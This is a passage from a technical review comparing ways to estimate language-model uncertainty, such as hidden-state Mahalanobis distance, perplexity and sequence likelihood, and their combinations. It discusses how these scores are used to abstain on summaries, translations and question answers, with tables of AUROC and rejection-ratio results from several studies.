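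On GoEmotions, another emotion dataset, the check correctly predicted that the method would fail. Softmax response, Mahalanobis distance and SelectiveNet didn't help meaningfully either. With a threshold based on the penalty for abstaining, softmax response rejected nearly every text when that penalty was less than 0.6 times the penalty for an error, and almost none when it was higher. Fan and colleagues didn't test HUQ, but a combination of softmax response and Mahalanobis distance would have had little useful signal to draw on in this dataset.

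## Combining distance and perplexity in summarization and translation

A classifier's density score concerns only the input, but with a text generator, researchers can also measure how far the output is from the training data. Ren and colleagues measured the input and output distances in summarization and translation, and combined them with perplexity.

The summarizer is PEGASUS, a language model pretrained for summarization and then trained further on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The translator is a smaller model trained on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. Each text gets an input RMD and an output RMD. The background data for translation is ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web, because the translator works on single sentences rather than documents. Single sentences from C4 gave similar results.

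A summarizer may repeat itself or write something irrelevant when its input is far from its training domain. The output background Gaussian is fitted to generated text, so it partly describes these bad summaries, while the in-domain Gaussian describes summaries written by people. A high output RMD can therefore indicate a bad summary as well as an unusual topic.

### Detecting unfamiliar texts

Perplexity is a poor detector of unfamiliar texts. On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, its AUROC is 0.424, worse than chance, whereas output RMD reaches 0.958. Perplexity does better on texts that differ more from news, scoring 0.851 on SAMSum (chat dialogues) and 0.909 on informal stories from Reddit, but output RMD scores 0.998 on both.

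In translation, the AUROC of perplexity ranges from 0.34 on IT texts to 0.66 on the Koran. Input RMD scores about 0.80 or more on every dataset except legal texts, where it scores 0.39. Of all the test sets, the legal texts share the largest proportion of their words with the training data, and the model translated them best. Failing to flag them therefore counts as an error in out-of-domain detection, even though the model didn't need to abstain on them.

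Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to distinguish in-domain embeddings from background embeddings. This method is closely related to RMD. If the in-domain and background Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms of the two distances would cancel, and RMD would be a linear function of the embedding, like the one logistic regression fits. On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the logistic regression is a better detector than RMD, with an AUROC of 0.989. However, its scores for news from other publishers largely overlap with its scores for chat dialogues, whereas RMD's scores for that news fall between those for the BBC articles and the dialogues.

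### Predicting the quality of a summary

Ren and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate the quality of summaries from 1 to 5, considering informativeness, faithfulness to the source and fluency. The workers rated summaries of 100 texts from each of four datasets. Each summary received three ratings, and the median was its quality score. The average score, divided by five, was 0.698 for XSum, 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.450 for Reddit and 0.376 for SAMSum. The summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles were nearly as good as the in-domain XSum summaries.

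Kendall's correlation measures how well a score predicts these ratings. It is the share of pairs of summaries that the score ranks in the right order, minus the share it ranks in the wrong order, so a random score would average zero. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order.

The correlation between perplexity and quality is 0.256 on XSum but 0.068 on SAMSum, which means that perplexity ranks about 63% and 53% of pairs correctly. With 100 summaries per dataset, the standard error is roughly 0.07, so the SAMSum value is indistinguishable from chance. Ren and colleagues also grouped the texts by RMD instead of by dataset, and the correlation again fell as distance grew, in both summarization and translation.

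They combine the scores in two ways. The first adds percentile ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\mathrm{PR}_{\text{ppx}}(x)+\mathrm{PR}_{\text{RMD}}(x),\qquad \mathrm{PR}(x)=100\,\frac{R(x)}{N},$$

where $R(x)$ is the rank of $x$ in a list of $N$ texts. Both scores have the same weight, so there is nothing to tune. The second is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and both distances:

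$$\hat q(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mathrm{PPL}(x)+\beta_2\,\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{input}}(x)+\beta_3\,\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{output}}(x).$$

They fit the coefficients on a random 10% of the data, using an automatic measure of quality as the target. For summaries this is ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary. For translations it is BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation against a reference.

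The table gives correlations with the human ratings, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher is better. The last column pools all 400 summaries.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
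| Logistic regression on outputs | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression on all three scores | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On the pooled summaries, both combinations beat perplexity by a wide margin, but they beat output RMD by much less. The rank sum's increase from 0.385 to 0.415 over output RMD means that it orders only one or two more pairs in every hundred correctly. Without a paired test, it isn't clear that this gain would recur on another 400 summaries.

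On XSum, combining the scores doesn't help, since the rank sum gets 0.250 and perplexity alone gets 0.256. Distance barely predicts the quality of in-domain summaries, so at best adding it does little harm. Combining helps most on CNN/DailyMail, where perplexity and output RMD are about equally weak and their rank sum does nearly twice as well as either. On Reddit and SAMSum, the rank sum does worse than output RMD alone, as expected when perplexity adds mostly noise, although differences of this size could be chance.

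Input RMD has a pooled correlation of 0.336 but almost none within XSum, CNN/DailyMail or Reddit. Most of the pooled correlation arises because its scores differ between datasets, which also differ in average quality. The logistic regression is better at detecting unfamiliar texts, but its pooled correlation is only 0.213. It gives similar scores to news from other publishers and chat dialogues, although the summaries of the news are far better. Adding its ranks to those of perplexity gives a correlation of 0.330, well below the 0.415 from combining perplexity with output RMD in the same way.

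Ren and colleagues also compared these scores with a separate model that checks whether the document supports the summary. That model scored 0.337 on XSum, better than perplexity and both combinations, and 0.381 on the pooled summaries. For in-domain summaries, it is therefore a better choice than the combinations if the operator can run another model.

### Translation

The translations have no human ratings, so the correlations below are with BLEURT. The first row gives the average BLEURT score of each dataset, and "held-out" means unseen sentences from the training distribution. The table shows six of the ten test sets, and the last column pools all ten.

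| | Held-out | Legal | Medical | IT | Subtitles | Koran | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average BLEURT | 0.674 | 0.781 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0.552 | 0.491 | |
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.286 |
| Output RMD | 0.086 | 0.135 | −0.026 | −0.056 | 0.061 | −0.077 | 0.170 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.152 | 0.356 |
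| Linear regression | 0.318 | 0.383 | 0.243 | 0.119 | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.352 |

Perplexity loses less of its predictive power in translation than in summarization and is the stronger of the two base scores on every dataset. Adding distance still raises the pooled correlation from 0.286 to 0.356, or to 0.361 with input RMD. COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations, has a correlation of 0.336.

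Most of this gain must come from comparisons between datasets. Koran verses are far from the training data and the model translates them badly, so distance correctly ranks them as riskier than legal texts. Among Koran verses, distance is slightly misleading, and adding it lowers the correlation from 0.222 to 0.152. This drop is probably real, because with about 1,000 sentences per dataset the standard error is about 0.02. Perplexity alone would therefore work better for someone translating only Koran verses.

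### The order of abstention

Correlations give equal weight to all pairs, whereas an abstention rule depends on which outputs it removes first. When Ren and colleagues plotted average quality against the abstention rate, the combined scores had the highest quality at almost every rate in both tasks. The areas under the summarization curves, based on human ratings, are 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD, 0.478 for the rank sum and 0.481 for the regression. (These areas aren't average qualities. The 400 summaries have an average quality of 0.537 without any abstention, so the areas probably cover only part of the range of abstention rates.)

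In translation, the area under the curve is 0.627 for perplexity, 0.618 for output RMD, 0.646 for the rank sum, 0.645 for the regression and 0.644 for COMET. The perplexity and RMD curves cross, so which of the two is better depends on the abstention rate.

With the rank sum, the summarizer abstains first on Reddit stories and chat dialogues. It keeps nearly all the CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles until its overall abstention rate reaches about 30%, and it keeps XSum articles longest. The translator abstains first on the Koran, subtitles and noisy Reddit comments, the three datasets with the lowest BLEURT scores, and last on legal and held-out texts. In both tasks, the system generally abstains earlier on datasets where its average output quality is lower.

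The rank sum also detects bad summaries of ordinary news. One of the CNN/DailyMail articles with the highest rank sums is about a man who fled from the police into a creek. The model's summary was "All images are copyrighted", a common failure for this model, and the raters gave it the lowest possible mark.

### Problems in deployment

A percentile rank depends on the other texts in the list. Suppose a system ranks 100 news articles. Article A is at the 60th percentile for perplexity and the 15th for distance, a total of 75. Article B is at the 30th and the 50th, a total of 80, so the system drops B before A. Now add 100 chat dialogues, all farther from the training data than either article. If 70 of them have a lower perplexity than A and 30 have a lower perplexity than B, A's total falls to 72.5 and B's to 55, so the system drops A before B.

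| | Perplexity rank | Distance rank | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A, 100 texts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Article B, 100 texts | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Article A, 200 texts | 65 | 7.5 | 72.5 |
| Article B, 200 texts | 30 | 25 | 55 |

The system now drops A before B, although neither article has changed. The dialogues halve the difference in distance rank between the two articles, so perplexity decides the order. The same effect may have helped the rank sum on XSum, where distance is uninformative. If the ranks came from the pooled test set, as the definition suggests, the distant texts left the XSum articles with similar distance ranks. In a stream of only in-domain articles, distance would count for more and the correlation might be lower than 0.250.

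A system that handles one text at a time needs a fixed reference set instead, such as HUQ's. But with only in-domain texts in the set, a chat dialogue and a slightly unusual article would get nearly the same distance rank if both were farther from the training data than almost every reference text.

The regression doesn't need ranks, but its target, ROUGE-1, is a flawed measure of quality. CNN/DailyMail summaries score 0.226 on ROUGE-1 and XSum summaries score 0.474, yet human raters found the CNN/DailyMail summaries only about 11% worse. The discrepancy is mainly due to style, since CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries are several sentences long and a model trained on XSum writes only one sentence. SAMSum summaries also score higher than Reddit summaries on ROUGE-1, but human raters rated the Reddit summaries higher. Even so, the regression predicts human ratings slightly better than the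 rank sum does.

The random 10% presumably contains examples from every test dataset, so the regression was fitted to reference outputs from the same sources it was tested on. An operator wouldn't have these for a new source. The rank sum does about as well without using any reference outputs from the test datasets, which makes it the safer choice for unlabelled sources.

### Later tests

The experiments use encoder-decoder models that are now old and small. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work for decoder-only models, the kind behind most current chatbots, but didn't test this. The density score is also harder to define for decoder-only models. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that the training data for these models are often proprietary, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as in-domain.

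Hofmann and colleagues repeated the detection experiments with PEGASUS trained on XSum. They left out ForumSum, one of the original dialogue datasets, because it had been retracted, but it was not used in the human ratings. On CNN/DailyMail, perplexity again failed, with an AUROC of 0.417, and output RMD again did well, with 0.934. The plain Mahalanobis distance of the output got only 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original study. Subtracting the background distance therefore seems to matter more than the original results suggested. This subtraction requires at least 1,024 background texts for this model, because with fewer the covariance matrix has no inverse.

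In translation, perplexity did much better than in the original study. Its AUROC was 0.913 on both IT texts and subtitles, compared with 0.343 and 0.359. Averaged over eight datasets, it was slightly better than the plain distance of the output. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a source sentence has few valid translations, whereas an article has many valid summaries, so high perplexity in translation is more likely to mean that the model lacks knowledge. But this can't explain why the two studies disagree about translation. Both used a translator of the same basic design trained on WMT15, one for two million steps and the other for 100,000. This or another difference in training may be responsible.

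They mainly criticize the averaging of token embeddings. Suppose every in-domain text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so the distances between them can't separate the two groups. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted averages that use learned weights. With access to background texts, it raises the AUROC for CNN/DailyMail outputs from 0.934 to 0.995. Hofmann and colleagues didn't test whether this improves abstention, and the logistic regression in the original study shows that improving detection can make a score less useful for predicting quality.

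Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, measured this discrepancy directly in translation. They set each score's threshold to reject about 20% of in-domain sentences, then computed BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, on the remaining sentences. Across in-domain and shifted sentences, filtering by likelihood raised BLEU from 48.1 to 55.3. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance raised it by only 2.2 points, although it removed more sentences (33.5% versus 25.5%).

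Separating the shifts by type shows why. Some sentences were in a language the model hadn't learned, such as Catalan for a Spanish model. Their translations scored 18.3 BLEU, compared with 60.5 in-domain, and rejecting distant sentences raised overall BLEU by 5.2. In others, only the subject matter changed, and BLEU was 43.3, compared with 46.9 in-domain. The distance score rejected 63% of these sentences, most of them presumably translated about as well as usual, and overall BLEU fell by 0.7. Likelihood improved BLEU for both types of shift. The comparison somewhat favours likelihood, because Darrin and colleagues used a model with extra fine-tuning for that method. They tested neither RMD nor a combination of the two signals.

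Another approach is to build distance into the model's probabilities. *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the last layer of T5, an encoder-decoder model, with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions depend on the distance from the training data. The likelihood of a summary then reflects both distance and confidence, so there is no need to choose a weight for combining them. Across XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit, the new layer alone left ROUGE-1 almost unchanged (36.2 compared with 36.1) and made the token probabilities slightly less well calibrated. The clearest gains in abstention came from combining it with dropout sampling or an ensemble, so the results give little support for using the distance-aware layer by itself.

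Other work on encoder-decoder models has focused on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, found that density scores often do this better than deep ensembles, with much less computation.

Combining the signals works less well in a benchmark with a 12-billion-parameter language model. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), a version of HUQ with Mahalanobis distance has an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.08 on XSum and two translation datasets, compared with 0.17 for perplexity. The two scores are about equal on translation, but HUQ does worse on XSum. Each dataset is tested separately, so HUQ can't benefit from abstaining more often on datasets where the model does badly, which was the main source of the gain in the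 original translation results.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) later replaced distance with the consistency of several sampled outputs, which it combines with confidence. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses distance but measures it for each token.

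## Combining hidden-state distance and sequence likelihood in large language models

Ren and colleagues tested a summarizer and a translator whose training sets were known. Developers of general-purpose language models often keep their training data secret, so an operator can't measure how far an answer lies from it. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the training data might not help much even if available, because a model's performance on it would vary and could be low for some tasks. An answer could resemble the training data and still be of a kind the model often gets wrong.

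The study therefore replaces the training data with a reference set of the model's own answers to a few thousand prompts, usually restricted to answers that are good enough. The density score now measures how far a new answer lies from answers the model got right. The Δ-MDS score in *Know When to Abstain* instead compares the distances to right and wrong examples.

The meaning of a large distance depends on the reference set. Suppose an operator builds the set from correct trivia answers, mostly names and dates, and then uses the model for questions about medicines. Nearly every medical answer will be far from the reference set, whether it is right or wrong. A set of correct medical answers would make the distance more informative, but someone has to check that those answers are correct first. The operator also has to rebuild the set whenever the model changes, because a new version computes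 different embeddings.

### Measuring before averaging

Ren and colleagues average the embeddings of a text's tokens and then measure the distance of the average. The 2025 method measures the distance of each token and then averages the distances. Write $d(a,b)=(a-b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-b)$, and let $\bar h$ be the average of the token embeddings $h_1,\dots,h_N$. With the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in both cases, the two results are related by

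$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(h_i,\mu)=d(\bar h,\mu)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(h_i,\bar h).$$

Averaging the embeddings first discards the last term, which is the spread of the tokens around their own average. Suppose one of ten tokens is 10 standard deviations from the reference mean and the other nine are at the mean. The average embedding is 1 standard deviation away, so its squared distance is 1, but the average of the ten squared distances is 10.

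Token distances also separate the texts in Hofmann and colleagues' example, even though the texts' averages are all near (0, 0). The two coordinates of a token are almost equal in the familiar texts and have opposite signs in the unfamiliar ones, and the covariance matrix captures this. If each coordinate has noise with variance 0.01, the average token distance is 2 for familiar texts and about 200 for unfamiliar ones.

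Token embeddings also provide more data for estimating the covariance than averaged answers do. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, represents each token by 4,096 numbers in every layer. A covariance matrix fitted to 2,000 answers, each averaged into one vector of that size, has no inverse. If each answer has 50 tokens, the same answers provide 100,000 token embeddings, although tokens from one answer are far from independent.

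### From token distances to a hybrid score

To build the reference set, the operator collects prompts, has the model answer them and gets a quality score for each answer. The score can come from a human annotator, another language model or a comparison with a reference answer. On five of the eleven datasets in the experiments, an answer counts as good if it exactly matches the reference. On the other six, it must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

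For each layer $l$, the method then computes the mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ of the hidden states, the vectors that the layer produces for the tokens of the good answers. A new answer $y$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ gets one score per layer, the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD):

$$u_{\mathrm{ATMD}}(y,l)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big).$$

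ATRMD is the relative version, whose background Gaussian comes from tokens that the model generates for prompts from a broader dataset.

The best layer varies by task, so the supervised versions, SATMD and SATRMD, use all the layers. The layer scores are strongly correlated, and the method compresses them into ten numbers by principal component analysis. A linear regression then predicts the answer's quality from these numbers. The method fits the Gaussians on one part of the data and the regression on another to avoid artificially small distances. It then refits the Gaussians on all the data, so the final distances differ slightly from those the regression was trained on.

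The study adds sequence likelihood in two ways. One is to give the regression the probability of the whole answer as an eleventh feature $P(y\mid x)$:

$$\hat u(y)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{10}\beta_j f_j(y)+\beta_{11}P(y\mid x).$$

For long answers, this feature is tiny (about 0.0000014 for 128 tokens with probability 0.9 each), so the regression would need a very large coefficient to use it. Its logarithm would be a more natural choice.

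The other way to combine distance and likelihood is to use HUQ, with sequence probability as the confidence score and SATRMD in place of the density score. HUQ uses ranks, so tiny probabilities cause no difficulty. But SATRMD predicts quality, so HUQ's "in-distribution" inputs are now those whose answers the regression predicts will be good, whether or not they are close to the reference set.

The versions need different amounts of labelled data:

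| Score | Reference set | Other uses of quality labels | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ATMD | All answers | None | No |
| ATMD, ATRMD | Good answers | None | No |
| SATMD, SATRMD | Good answers | Fitting the regression | No |
| SATRMD + probability | Good answers | Fitting the regression | Yes |
| HUQ-SATRMD | Good answers | Fitting the regression and choosing HUQ's settings | Yes |

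ATMD still needs labels to select the good answers, even though it doesn't train a regression. On most datasets, the supervised hybrids got nearly the same results with 200 to 500 labelled answers as with 2,000 to 5,000.

### Results on familiar tasks

The main experiments test Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open-weight models from 2024, on eleven datasets. Three datasets are for summarization, and the other eight contain questions, including school mathematics (GSM8k) and multiple-choice exams (MMLU). The experiments measure performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

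Without the regression, the distances of averaged embeddings had a PRR close to or below zero on most datasets. ATMD, which measures distances before averaging, did better on every dataset except SAMSum, where all versions were about equal. It usually worked best with the middle layers. Restricting the reference set to good answers raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

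The table gives the results for Llama with the supervised scores, which use labelled data from the same dataset as the test. Quality is measured by accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and by AlignScore for the other datasets. SAR, a sampling-based score, generates five additional answers and checks how similar they are. SAPLMA is a probe, a small model trained on hidden states from one middle layer to predict whether an answer is true.

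| Dataset | Sequence probability | SATRMD | SATRMD + probability | HUQ-SATRMD | SAPLMA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.044 |
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.217 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.179 | 0.154 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.211 | 0.155 | 0.032 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.192 |
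| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.465 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.388 | 0.440 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 | 0.522 | 0.710 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.598 | 0.455 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 | 0.481 | 0.284 |

Five of the datasets also have results for ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, making 16 results per model. Adding the sequence probability to SATRMD raises its average over all 16 from 0.35 to 0.41 with Llama and from 0.37 to 0.45 with Gemma. The sequence probability alone averages 0.22 with Llama and 0.14 with Gemma. SAR averages about 0.25 with either model and multiplies the running time by eight, whereas the hybrids add less than 8%.

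Despite these averages, the combination is often no better than one of its parts. The regression with the added probability beats both SATRMD and the sequence probability in 8 of the 16 results with Llama and 9 of 16 with Gemma. On TriviaQA, adding the probability raises Llama's PRR by 0.31, but the probability alone does almost as well as the combination. The most impressive gain is on MMLU, where Llama's combined score is 0.816 and neither part exceeds 0.504. With Gemma, however, the combination scores 0.769 on MMLU, below the 0.784 of the sequence probability alone.

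The gains from combining the two measures are more consistent on GSM8k and TruthfulQA. On GSM8k, the combination scores 0.642 with Llama and 0.669 with Gemma, compared with 0.606 and 0.550 for the better measure alone. On TruthfulQA, it scores 0.353 and 0.368, compared with 0.277 and 0.293. The size of the gain is uncertain because these are single values without a spread, and TruthfulQA has only 409 test questions.

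Sequence probability is also easy to beat on long answers because, unlike perplexity, it isn't corrected for length. On MedQUAD with Gemma, it scores −0.389 by ROUGE-L, while perplexity scores 0.757 and the hybrid regression that includes sequence probability scores 0.711. The ranking depends on the quality measure, though. By AlignScore, the hybrid scores 0.528 and perplexity 0.321. Operators whose models give long answers should compare a hybrid with both perplexity and raw sequence probability.

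The study also tests these methods on individual claims in long answers by Mistral 7B. SATRMD detects false claims with an AUROC of 0.647, while claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a confidence score for single claims, reaches 0.716. Combining the two scores raises the AUROC to 0.739 with the regression and 0.750 with HUQ.

### Results on unseen tasks

To test the method on an unfamiliar task, the study holds out one dataset, trains on 400 examples from each of the others, and tests on the held-out one. The table shows PRR for Llama, with the same quality measures as before.

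| Unseen dataset | Sequence probability | SATRMD + probability | HUQ-SATRMD | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 | 0.075 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 | 0.009 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 | −0.097 |

The regression with the added probability loses much of its advantage. On TruthfulQA, its PRR falls from 0.353 to 0.122, less than half that of the sequence probability, which needs no training. HUQ is safer, since it is never much worse than the sequence probability in this table. But the two are practically equal on SAMSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, so nearly all of HUQ's average advantage comes from MMLU and SciQ.

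Oddly, HUQ does better on MMLU without any MMLU training data (0.770) than with it (0.609), so the settings chosen on the MMLU data were evidently poor. The study doesn't give results for SATRMD alone on unseen tasks, so these experiments compare the hybrids with only one of their two parts.

### Does the distance help, or the trained probe?

SATRMD could perform well because answers far from the reference set are more often wrong, or because hidden states contain information about correctness that a trained model can extract with or without distances. An operator who wants to avoid labelling needs to know which explanation is right.

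The results for ATMD are evidence that distance itself signals risk, because they don't depend on a regression. However, ATMD uses labels to select its reference set, and choosing the best layer for each task also requires labels. The results for SATRMD are weaker evidence because its regression can give a layer's distance a negative weight, which makes an answer look safer the farther it is from the reference set at that layer. A high PRR for SATRMD therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar answers are riskier.

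SAPLMA is a probe trained directly on hidden states, without distances. With Llama, SATRMD beats it in 13 of the 16 results. With Gemma, SAPLMA does better in 9 of 16, and the averages are nearly equal, at 0.37 for SATRMD and 0.36 for SAPLMA. Distance features are therefore a useful way to summarise hidden states, but not clearly better than training on the hidden states directly.

SAPLMA fails on unseen tasks, but this doesn't prove that distances transfer better, because the hybrids, unlike SAPLMA, include the sequence probability, which works on any task. The study lacks a fair comparison, which would train a plain probe on the same layers and combine it with the sequence probability in the same way.

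Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, compare a density with a probe more directly. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 training prompts and represent every answer by a text embedding. A small network then learns to predict the distribution of these embeddings from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. For a prompt with hidden state $h$, the predicted density of an answer embedding $z$ is a Gaussian mixture:

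$$q(z\mid h)=\sum_k \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\big(z;\mu_k(h),\mathrm{diag}\,\sigma_k^2(h)\big).$$

Training needs no correctness labels. At run time, the network provides two scores without further sampling. The first is the entropy of $q$, which is available before the model writes anything and is high if the model would give answers with many different meanings. The second is the density of the actual answer, which shows whether the model usually gives that kind of answer to such a prompt.

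Across seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the entropy detects wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on an open-ended version of MMLU. A logistic regression trained on the same kind of hidden state does better, with 0.771 and 0.679, but it requires correctness labels for training.

The density of the answer has a different weakness. It distinguishes right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.519 to 0.616, although it distinguishes the model's own answer from a random answer to another prompt with 0.895 to 0.989. If the question asks who wrote a novel, a recipe is an unusual answer, but the wrong novelist is not. Phillips and colleagues call this density a likelihood, but it is a density over meanings, not the probability of the token sequence. They leave combining the density with the entropy to future work and don't test combining it with sequence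 likelihood.

### Other ways to combine signals from one answer

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a combination of scores with its individual components. Its system, DUE, estimates when a vision-language model misjudges the intention behind a social-media post or a purchase. One score estimates whether the picture and the text belong together, mainly from the similarity of their embeddings. This score measures the distance between two parts of the input, not the distance between the input and the training data.

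The other score measures uncertainty in the output. For each token, DUE mixes the hidden states of the last five layers using ten sets of random weights, then converts each mixture into token probabilities. It averages these probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as the token's uncertainty. A small network trained to detect wrong outputs turns the sequence of token uncertainties into one score. This method combines hidden states and output probabilities without generating a second answer.

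DUE avoids the problem of different units by converting both scores into probabilities. It fits the conversion of the input score on labelled matches and mismatches, and that of the output score only on matched inputs. If $a$ is the probability of a mismatch and $e$ is the probability of a wrong output given a match, the total risk is

$$u_{\mathrm{DUE}}=a+(1-a)e.$$

With $a=0.3$ and $e=0.4$, the risk is 0.58. This calculation uses the general formula for the probability of error and assumes that every answer to an input from the other source is wrong. This assumption fits DUE's definition of failure, which counts every mismatched input as unreliable whatever the model writes, but it would overstate the risk for shifted inputs that the model can handle.

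On a dataset of social-media posts in which half the inputs are mismatched, the output score alone has an AUROC of 0.588 for detecting unreliable cases, and the input score alone has 0.790. Combining them raises the AUROC to 0.806 and lowers the AURC from 0.607 for the input score alone to 0.596. The gain is small, and each AUROC has a spread of about 0.01. Part of the input score's large lead comes from the test's design, because Gao and colleagues created the mismatches by pairing pictures with the wrong text.

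DUE's formula matters more for the probabilities than for the ranking. The plain average of $a$ and $e$ gives an AUROC of 0.799, almost as good as the formula's. But if $a$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.1, the average is 0.5 although the true risk is 0.91. The average gap between predicted and actual error rates is 0.264 with the plain average and 0.059 with DUE's formula. Accurate probabilities are necessary for setting a threshold by the cost of a review, but the ranking is enough when the review budget is fixed.

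Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, use 70 numbers to describe the path that hidden states follow from one token to the next. The numbers measure how smooth the path is, how large its steps are and how widely its points are spread. They hypothesise that the path is smooth when a model is confident and irregular when it is unsure. The answers come from GPT-4o, whose hidden states aren't accessible, so they pass each question and answer through BERT and use BERT's hidden states.

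A set of decision trees takes the 70 numbers and an embedding of the text as input and is trained to predict whether the answer is correct. The table shows the AUROC of each part and of the combination.

| Dataset | Path features | Text embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.573 | 0.682 | 0.683 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.460 | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.543 | 0.683 | 0.686 |

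On FEVER and WikiBio, the path features add almost nothing to the embedding. On SciFact, the combination is worse than the path features alone, and all three scores are worse than chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the embedding's result to a shift in domain and style. But reversing the score would raise its AUROC from 0.255 to 0.745, so it contains a strong signal with the wrong sign. A difference between the training and test labels could also cause the wrong sign.

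These experiments use the answer's average log-probability, computed with an open-weight model, only as a baseline, and it scores between 0.438 and 0.505. They don't combine it with the path features, so they can't show whether path features and likelihood complement each other.

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also compares hidden-state and probability scores without combining them, but on newer models. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a score based on changes in the hidden states has an AUROC of 0.696, while the entropy of the output sequence gets 0.462. On questions about medical records, entropy does better, with an area under the curve of accuracy against rejection of 0.745, compared with 0.515 for the hidden-state score. A combination might be useful for a system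 that handles both kinds of question, if it could learn which score to rely on for each.

### Frontier and closed models

None of these studies tests a combination of hidden-state distance and sequence likelihood on a frontier model from 2026. The token-level distance experiments use models with at most 9 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues test the open-weight Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, but they only test the scores separately. Larger models may make different errors, so the gains on GSM8k and TruthfulQA might not carry over to them.

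Outside users of a closed model can't run the test. Kang and colleagues sort uncertainty methods by whether they need only the text, token probabilities as well, or the model's internal states. Mahalanobis distance belongs to the last group, which requires running the model locally. If a service returns token probabilities, its users can compute the sequence likelihood, but not ATMD or the density that Phillips and colleagues predict from the prompt's hidden state.

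Running the answer through an open model, as Yang and colleagues do with BERT, provides hidden states but changes what the score measures. If two closed models give the same answer to the same question, the open model computes the same hidden states for both, even if one produced it reliably and the other by chance. The company that runs a closed model has that model's own hidden states, so it could compute the distance from them and return it with each answer.

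## Combining scores as p-values

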